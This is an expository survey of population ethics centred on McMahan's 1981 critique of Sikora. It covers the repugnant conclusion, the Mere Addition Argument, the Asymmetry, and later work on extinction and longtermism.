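Sikora admitted that the Total View implies the repugnant conclusion, but thought this less damaging than it looked. One of his defences was that the larger population would be no worse off than people are now, because the average life in the actual world is barely worth living. McMahan found this very implausible, because it would mean that nearly everyone who is worse off than average, perhaps most people alive, has a life not worth living and is mistaken in valuing it.

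McMahan also thought the defence failed to answer the objection. People who reject the repugnant conclusion object to ranking the larger population above one in which everyone is better off, and they can do so without thinking that the larger population is bad in itself. For example, ten billion people at level 1 have a total well-being of 10 billion, while one billion people at level 9.9 have a total of 9.9 billion. The Total View therefore ranks the first population higher, although everyone in the second is almost ten times as well off. Even if Sikora is right that our own lives are like those in the larger population, that does not make this ranking more attractive. For the same reason, McMahan rejected a proposal by Robert Scott, another contributor to the collection, to give less weight to the well-being of future people. This discount might spare present people from having to make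 themselves worse off to expand the population, but it would not change how the Total View compares the two populations.

Sikora also defended the Total View by arguing, as Sumner did, that in practice it would never require us to lower everyone's quality of life by adding vast numbers of people. This factual claim is reasonable because, as Parfit explained, it takes many resources just to make a life worth living, so spreading resources over an enormous population would not produce the greatest total. But McMahan thought this should not comfort utilitarians, who ought to regret being unable to increase well-being by adding people just as they regret being unable to increase it by improving lives.

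Parfit made a similar point about the view that only the relief of suffering matters. On that view, the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be the best outcome. Replying that we cannot bring it about is no defence, since the view still implies that we should wish we could. His point seems right if we are asking whether a theory ranks outcomes correctly, though someone who only wants guidance on policy may care less about rankings they will never use.

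Sikora's reply, *Classical utilitarianism and Parfit's repugnant conclusion* (1981), followed McMahan's essay in the same issue of *Ethics*, on pages 128 to 133.

### The Mere Addition Argument

Rejecting the Total View is not enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because Parfit had found an argument for that conclusion that does not assume that the total matters or that creating extra happy people has value. The following numbers illustrate the version in McMahan's essay.

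1. In outcome A there are ten people at level 100.
2. A+ contains the same ten people and another ten at level 50, who live on the other side of the world and have no contact with them. A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and do not affect anyone else.
3. In B there are twenty people at level 80. B is better than A+. Its total is higher (1,600 against 1,500), its average is higher (80 against 75), the worst-off people are better off, and there is no inequality.
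4. Since B is better than something that is not worse than A, B is better than A.

We can repeat the argument starting from B. Each round doubles the population and lowers its level by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about 10.5 million people at a level of roughly 1.2, and this outcome is supposed to be better than A.

The Average View blocks the argument by implying that A+ is worse than A. McMahan took this as another reason to reject the Average View, since adding the extra people makes nobody worse off. Someone might object instead to the inequality in A+, though no injustice produced it and the only alternative in this comparison is that the worse-off people never exist.

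It may also seem unfair that the original ten people fall from 100 to 80. Parfit answered by supposing that A+ had always been the actual state of the world. We can still ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, which most of us would deny, and then whether a change to B would have been an improvement. He added that we cannot call A+ worse than A simply because it is worse than B and we already believe that B is worse than A, since that would reject one of three inconsistent beliefs only because it conflicts with the other two.

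In a footnote, McMahan reported a weakness that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had found in step 4. A+ may be not worse than A without being at least as good as A, because the two may be only partly comparable. If the extra ten people were at level 51 instead of 50, the result would be better than A+ but not necessarily better than A. If A and A+ are related in this way, the argument shows only that B is not worse than A. McMahan thought the weakened argument would still lead to the conclusion that the enormous population is not worse than A, which is hard enough to believe.

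However, the repetition no longer works as it stands, because with partial comparability "not worse than" is not transitive. A+ is not worse than A, and A is not worse than the outcome with the extra people at 51, yet A+ is worse than that outcome. One can still reach McMahan's conclusion in a single large round, by adding 1,000 people at level 1 to the original ten and then putting all 1,010 at level 2. The second step raises the total, the average and the level of the worst-off, so the result is not worse than A. But now ten people lose 98 units each so that a thousand can gain one each, which is harder to accept than the smaller losses in the gradual version.

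Parfit's second argument of 1986 avoids the problem by making every step an improvement. He begins with a world like A+ and adds a great many people at level 45, but this time he also raises everyone already there to 105. Then the best-off group loses a little, and an equally large worse-off group gains much more. "Better than" is transitive, so if we accept each step, we must accept the repugnant conclusion.

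### Qualities that numbers cannot replace

McMahan first asked whether Glover's proposal, that extra lives cannot make up for the loss of certain qualities, could be a version of the Total View. If the lesser and better lives are measured on one scale, and the lesser lives have some positive value while the better lives have finite value, then enough lesser lives must have the greater total. One might object that a person can prefer a single unit of one good to any amount of another, but that preference may not be based on his own well-being, and no single person has preferences that range over everybody's lives. McMahan therefore treated the proposal as an alternative to the Total View.

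Glover's alternative blocks the direct route to the repugnant conclusion, but the Mere Addition Argument is still a problem for it. Glover presumably has to reject the move from an unequal population to an equal one at which the valued qualities disappear. Suppose they disappear below level 60. Two rounds of the argument lead to forty people at 64. The next round adds forty people at 32 and then puts all eighty at about 51. Glover would have to deny that this last change is an improvement, even though it raises the total, the average and the level of the worst-off people, and removes the inequality.

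If the qualities disappear only below level 2, this problem arises much later. But by then the argument has already led from ten people at level 100 to 1.3 million people at about level 2.3, and a defender of the theory has to accept that the second population is better, which is a weaker version of the repugnant conclusion. The argument shows that three plausible beliefs are inconsistent, so everyone has to give up at least one of them, and McMahan did not claim that Glover faced a special difficulty.

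Parfit developed a reply close to Glover's, which he called Perfectionism. He suggested that losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. In his example, the world loses Mozart's music in the first levelling step and Haydn's in the next. He introduced the idea in a section based partly on an unpublished paper by McMahan, using a choice between a century of ecstasy and an endless life of muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought the century would be better for him than any amount of the other life.

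The view that losing the best things in life outweighs any amount of lesser good gives a better reason for resisting the levelling step than concern for the best-off people does. But most good things lie on a fairly smooth scale. Some music is slightly less good than Haydn's, and other music is slightly less good than that, so it is hard to say why losing the best should outweigh any amount of what is nearly as good. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

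### Recent views of the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers have accepted the conclusion instead. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that an addition argument proves it and considers the intuition against it one of the best candidates for revision. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 authors, including several of the best-known writers on population ethics, agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research. They did not endorse the conclusion or the Total View.

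The authors disagreed about why. Some arguments on their list resemble Sikora's, such as the suggestion that lives barely worth living may not be much worse than our own, or that a theory's implications matter more in feasible cases than in impossible ones. McMahan's answers still apply to these. Others concern whether we can trust our reaction at all. Zuber and colleagues point out that we have a poor grasp of very large numbers, and may favour the smaller population because we imagine ourselves living in it. These arguments bear directly on the comparison McMahan thought was at fault.

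They also mention that the Average View has repugnant implications when other people exist who are unaffected by the choice. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant Conclusions*, showed that the same is true of many views philosophers had thought free of such implications. The reason lies in how averages are calculated. Suppose a million people already exist at level 0. Adding ten people at level 100 raises the average by about 0.001, while adding 2,000 people at level 1 raises it by about 0.002. The Average View therefore favours adding the 2,000 drab lives. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Repugnant Addition and find it nearly as hard to accept as the original repugnant conclusion. If they are right, the repugnant conclusion gives us much less reason to prefer averages to totals than Rawls supposed.

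Late in life, Parfit also came to think he had made a mistake. Zuber and colleagues quote his remark, published in 2017, that we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. They add that he might never have agreed with their statement. Economists were still trying to avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025).

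## What the arguments imply for the long-term future and human extinction

Choices that affect the far future can change both how well off people will be and whether there will be any people. McMahan listed these as separate questions at the start of the 1981 essay, and a moral theory can cover one without covering the other. For example, someone who accepts the Asymmetry can hold that we must not leave later generations in misery and still see no reason for later generations to exist.

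### How well off future people will be

Schwartz accepted what the non-identity problem seems to imply, that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the distant future, though he later qualified this thesis. McMahan thought many readers would feel that Schwartz was "outsmarting" them. In Dennett's "Philosophical Lexicon", this joke verb means to accept the conclusion that an opponent offered as a reduction to absurdity.

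Schwartz's premise was that if a policy is required, we must owe it to someone, and his only argument was that he could not see how it could be otherwise. McMahan suggested in a footnote that this might have seemed obvious because "obligation" has two senses. In the narrow sense, we owe every obligation to some particular person, but obligations are only one kind of moral reason. In the wide sense, the word covers all moral reasons, and there is no ground for thinking that we must owe each one to somebody. Schwartz's premise is plausible in the narrow sense, but his conclusion about the distant future needs the wide one. This distinction removes an argument for ignoring people in the distant future, though it does not explain what is wrong with leaving them badly off.

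Some philosophers thought rights could explain how a policy can wrong future people who owe their existence to it. If everyone has a right to a certain minimum level of welfare, a policy that leaves future people below that level violates their rights. Creating the enormous population in the repugnant conclusion would be wrong for the same reason. The right would also support the Asymmetry, because creating a miserable child violates the child's right, while failing to create a happy child violates nobody's.

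McMahan pointed out that the non-identity problem returns for lives just above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 40. One policy requires small sacrifices now and leaves people in two centuries at level 90. Another gives small benefits now and leaves a different set of people at level 41. The second policy makes nobody worse off and violates nobody's right to the minimum, yet it seems wrong.

The right to a minimum also faces a formal objection. The people below the minimum could not have existed above it, so they seem to have rights that we can violate but never honour. McMahan thought a defender could meet this objection. We sometimes avoid a relationship because we could not honour the rights the other person would gain from it. For example, someone who declines to hire a worker he could not pay respects a right that nobody yet has. We could respect the right to a minimum in the same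 way, by not creating people whose right to it we would violate.

His more serious objection was that rights give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The policy that lowers the quality of life is objectionable because we could have chosen a better one. A right to a minimum quality of life implies that it is objectionable for people below the minimum to exist, even when nobody happier could have existed and their lives harm no one. Philosophers usually suppose that rights protect interests, but if a life at 35 benefits the person who lives it, a right against receiving that life works against the person's interests. A right to hear a painful truth can also work against someone's interests, but it protects the person's dignity or autonomy, which a right to welfare does not.

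McMahan added that a person who is later glad to have been born may in effect waive the right, much as we assume a child will later accept an operation that saved his life but left him disabled. If so, the right would do little to protect future people in general, since most people with lives worth living are presumably glad to be alive.

Discounting future welfare does not solve the Total View's problem either, as McMahan argued against Scott. Suppose two possible populations would both live 500 years from now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, each unit of their welfare counts for about 0.7 per cent of a unit today. The discount shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the population with the larger total is still better on the Total View, however low its members' quality of life.

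### Sikora's argument from mixed groups

Sikora's main argument for the Total View concerns whether there should be future people at all. It goes as follows:

1. Any large group of people we might create will almost certainly include some whose lives are wretched.
2. Their misery counts against creating the group.
3. If happy lives add no value, nothing in the lives of the other members counts in favour of creating it, so creating it is wrong, other things being equal.
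4. It is absurd to think that creating a large group of people is always wrong in this way.
5. Happy lives therefore add value.

Suppose the group has 1,000 members, of whom 990 would have well-being of 50 and ten would have well-being of −20. Their total well-being would be 49,500 − 200 = 49,300. If only misery counts, the total is −200, and we should not create the group, however many happy members it would have and however happy they would be.

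McMahan answered that in practice other things are not equal. For example, many people want children, and their wish may outweigh the misery of a few. The argument applies only where existing people gain nothing on balance from the newcomers, perhaps because they are indifferent. To test our intuitions about such a case, we also have to set aside any right to have children. He thought Sikora tended to overlook this condition, and that not everyone will share Sikora's reaction once they keep it in mind.

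But McMahan conceded that the argument "does present a challenge", and he intuitively agreed with Sikora. He found it implausible that creating a large, mainly happy group would be wrong when the effects on existing people balance out. He had difficulty reconciling this belief with a rejection of the repugnant conclusion.

In a footnote, McMahan gave two variants that he thought might be even more compelling, because they apply to a single child. The first starts from the suffering in every life, and became his later problem about how goods cancel bads. The second starts from risk. Any child has some small chance of a life worth not living, and this counts against having the child. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent, and the child's level of well-being would be −20 if things go badly and 50 if they go well. The expected misery is 0.2 units and the expected happiness is 49.5. Unless the chance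 of happiness can outweigh the chance of misery, it is wrong to have any child, other things being equal. McMahan argued that if it can outweigh the chance of misery, it should also count in favour of having the child. Later defenders of the Asymmetry have mostly attacked this last step.

### The nuclear survivors

Sikora also tried to show that theories that assign no value to extra happy people lead to a repugnant conclusion of their own. He imagined a few sterile survivors of a nuclear war whose lives are barely worth living. They can repopulate the world by raising many "test-tube babies", who will be quite happy, but doing so would make the survivors worse off. A theory that does not require present people to make sacrifices for possible people allows the survivors to refuse. Sikora concluded that such a theory favors a world with a very low level of happiness, and so implies the repugnant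 conclusion.

McMahan showed that this conclusion differs from the repugnant conclusion. In the repugnant conclusion, a larger population is better than a happier one because its total well-being is greater, but the survivors' world has both the smaller population and the smaller total. The Total View implies that the survivors should raise the children. Sikora's example could still be a problem for the rival theories, so McMahan asked what causes our reaction to it.

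If the survivors refuse to make sacrifices, the human race dies out. Many people think we must make sacrifices to prevent extinction but need not make them just to increase the number of happy people. McMahan suggested comparing this case with one in which the population would still recover if the survivors refused, slowly and without sacrifice. The example then loses much of its force, so the reaction may come from concern for humanity's survival and be weak evidence about the value of each extra life.

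The survivors are also badly placed to make the sacrifice, since a survivor at level 2 who gives up three units to raise the children ends at −1, with a life no longer worth living. The theories that Sikora attacked do not require the sacrifice, but they do not forbid it either. Nor do they imply that the emptier world is better, since person-affecting theories evaluate changes by their effects on people and do not rank whole worlds. McMahan concluded that the example has some force but is a weaker objection than the repugnant conclusion.

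### Whether the Asymmetry makes extinction good

Later philosophers used Sikora's mixed group in an argument about the end of humanity. In 2004, Nils Holtug imagined that the last few people on earth are equally happy to have children or to have none. If they have children, some of their descendants will be miserable. Under the Asymmetry, that misery counts against having children, but the happiness of the other descendants does not count in favor, so it seems better for humanity to end.

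Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, rejects the inference. He treats the Asymmetry as a view about value, on which adding bad lives makes an outcome worse in one respect and adding good lives makes it neither better nor worse. The argument for extinction then depends on the principle that combining something bad with something neutral always gives a bad result. Mogensen uses an example like the following to show why defenders of the Asymmetry should deny this principle.

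| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B only adds lives worth living to A, so A is not better than B. C is plausibly better than B, because the third person gains four units and the second loses two. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which the Asymmetry rules out. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a miserable life as well as a happy one. The same reasoning applies to Sikora's group. Having all 1,000 people at level 1 is not worse than having none of them, and the actual mixture, with its total of 49,300, is plausibly better than having them all at level 1.

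Mogensen follows Broome in treating outcomes that are "neither better nor worse" than each other as incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, adding someone at level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would each be as good as adding nobody, and so as good as each other, even though the person is better off at level 6. If the outcomes are incomparable, neutral additions can offset bad ones, and Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

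The step from B to C is the easiest to resist because it pushes one person below zero for the sake of another. Someone who thinks no benefit to others can make up for that can still conclude that extinction is better. But to show that the Asymmetry does not by itself make extinction good, Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that a defender of the Asymmetry may accept the step.

The same neutrality makes it harder to say that extinction would be bad. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen compares a person living alone at welfare level 5 with an outcome in which that person is at 6 and someone else exists at 1. The second outcome seems better, since the first person gains and the newcomer's life is worth living. But it would be better still for both to live at 5, and on the Asymmetry that is not better than the first person living alone at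 5. So the second outcome is not better than the first either, and adding the newcomer has cancelled the value of the first person's gain. If human survival has some further value, such as the continuation of art or science, the neutral addition of future people might cancel that value too.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, considers what we ought to do, which is closer to McMahan's original formulation in terms of reasons. In one case, Adam exists anyway with a good life, and we can also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose welfare would be −1. Abel has a complaint if we create all three, but nobody has one if we create no one. It seems to follow that we should create nobody and, by extension, should welcome extinction. Thomas finds this uncompelling and, using a distinction of Joshua Gert's that resembles Pummer's, suggests that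 Eve's and Cain's happiness can justify creating the group without requiring it.

This is a direct reply to McMahan's footnote. Happiness can outweigh misery even if we would do nothing wrong by ignoring it as a reason to create someone. McMahan's later complaint that such a view is ad hoc still applies, since the distinction describes the role happiness would have to play without explaining why it plays that role.

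Thomas's main aim is to extend the Asymmetry to uncertain choices, which earlier theories of it had hardly addressed. Three general principles reduce every risky choice to risk-free ones, so that a theorist only has to say what to do when the outcomes are certain. On the version that Thomas sketches, we add up three things:

- the effect on the people who will exist whatever we do;
- the difference in welfare between the people who exist only if we choose one option and an equal number who exist only if we choose the other;
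- the welfare of any surplus people in the larger population, but only if it is negative.

When we are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected welfare. If creating three happy people would lower Adam's welfare by one unit, their happiness would not count in favor of creating them, so his loss would decide against it. If the same loss would instead prevent three lives with a welfare of −1 each, Adam ought to accept it, because it would avoid three units of misery. Thomas concludes that the Asymmetry tends to make the long-term future less important, but that many versions of it would still demand sacrifices from the present generation, especially to reduce the number of bad future lives and how bad they are.

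### McMahan on extinction

McMahan returned to the subject in "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation" (2024), which does not seem to have been published. Roberts (2025) reports its main arguments in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* McMahan shares the common view that extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events", and uses a case of Glover's to look for an explanation. In this case, everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. Nobody who exists is worse off, so if taking the pill is bad, it must be because of the people who could have had good lives. According to Roberts, McMahan now thinks that these people matter for their own sakes as well as impersonally, whereas in 2009 he held that the reason to create someone must be impersonal.

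McMahan also applies Sikora's argument to a case in which we could populate another planet with a vast number of people. Nearly all of them would have lives well worth living, but the rest would not. McMahan argues that if the happy lives count for nothing, we would be required to leave the planet empty, which he finds unacceptable.

Roberts agrees that we may populate the planet but defends the Asymmetry by considering each possible person separately. Each has a very high chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. We may take such a gamble for our own child, so we may take it for each of these people. This argument does not assume that one person's happiness makes up for another's misery. Roberts still thinks the populated planet would turn out worse than the empty one, whereas Mogensen denies that this follows from the Asymmetry. Roberts's defence depends on our not knowing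 who will be miserable. If we could identify those people before creating them, the gamble would no longer be a good one for each person, and Sikora's problem would return.

Roberts objects more broadly that McMahan has not shown why a loss should count against an outcome in which the person who suffers it never exists. She argues that possible people may matter without all their losses mattering. She holds that a loss can count against an outcome only if the person who suffers it does or will exist in that outcome.

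McMahan's paper ends with a dilemma. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, then the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe, and so is the reason to create a better-off person instead of a less well-off one. If the reason to create a well-off person is much stronger, it explains why extinction would be so bad, but it also implies a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept. One could reply that even weak reasons add up when there are enough possible people. But then they could also outweigh the reason to save an existing person's life, which McMahan found very hard to believe in 2009.

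### The longtermist argument

Much of the recent literature on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to our effects on the distant future, relies on the large number of people who could exist. Thomas gives an illustrative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if things go smoothly. A one-in-a-million chance of that many extra lives is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the eight billion people now alive. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, also start from the astronomical number of possible people, and add the premise that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens.

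Giving equal weight to happiness at all times rules out discounting, but it does not settle whether extra happy lives have value. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can weigh happiness equally at all times and still think nothing is lost when possible people never exist. This disagreement matters most for extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of the world's population with one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between them was greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and none at all, because only extinction prevents all later generations. If the absence of those generations is no loss, the difference between the two catastrophes is the smaller one, because the deaths of the last 1 per cent are a small part of the harm.

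Other parts of the longtermist case depend less on the value of extra lives. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues that many moral views besides totalism support strong longtermism. Preventing bad future lives, the subject of Thomas's conclusion, is one long-term aim that the Asymmetry allows.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant for the sake of argument that social value increases with the number of good lives, regardless of when people live them, and that nearly all of those lives are in the distant future. They still deny that preventing extinction must be the best use of a philanthropist's money. The usual argument that it is assumes that the population would recover from any smaller catastrophe, and they test that assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

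Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe by the percentage of current lives that would be lost. For extinction, both figures are 100 per cent, so the ratio is 1. If a catastrophe kills 10 per cent of people now but the population recovers and only 1 per cent of future lives are lost, the ratio is 0.1. If the population instead stays 10 per cent smaller for ever, the ratio is 1, and preventing the catastrophe is as cost-effective as preventing extinction. The ratio can rank interventions because they assume that governments already divide their spending to save as many current lives as possible. Where governments neglect a risk, a philanthropist would need to know more than the ratio.

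Whether the population recovers from a catastrophe depends on why people have children. In a model where couples aim for a family size set by social norms, survivors have no reason to replace the missing people. In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic model of fertility, a catastrophe that kills workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children, and the long-run population loss can be proportionally larger than the initial loss. The population reliably recovers only in the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size. But in that model a permanent increase in resources would also raise the population permanently, so saving lives need not be the best policy.

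A disaster that destroys people and property in equal proportion is worse in this respect. If half the population and half the capital disappear, each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and economic incentives to have children stay the same. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie adds that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if natural resources shrink in the same proportion. These results challenge the special priority given to preventing extinction, but do not show that preventing it is unimportant. They also depend on the same causes of fertility operating for a very long time, and Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their cost estimates.

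These later authors linked population theory to longtermism. In 1981 McMahan asked what reasons there might be to ensure that the human race survives indefinitely, but he did not estimate how many people could live in the future or argue that their number should determine present policy. In his discussion of the nuclear survivors, extinction made the example harder to interpret.

McMahan ended the essay by suggesting why the subject is so difficult. He suspected that our intuitions about it were "borrowed from other areas" of morality. People in the past had little power to affect later generations deliberately and rarely considered that human action might end the species, so they had little occasion to form beliefs about such choices directly. He therefore thought it would be unsurprising if these problems exposed conflicts among our common-sense beliefs, and if every consistent theory had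 some unappealing features.
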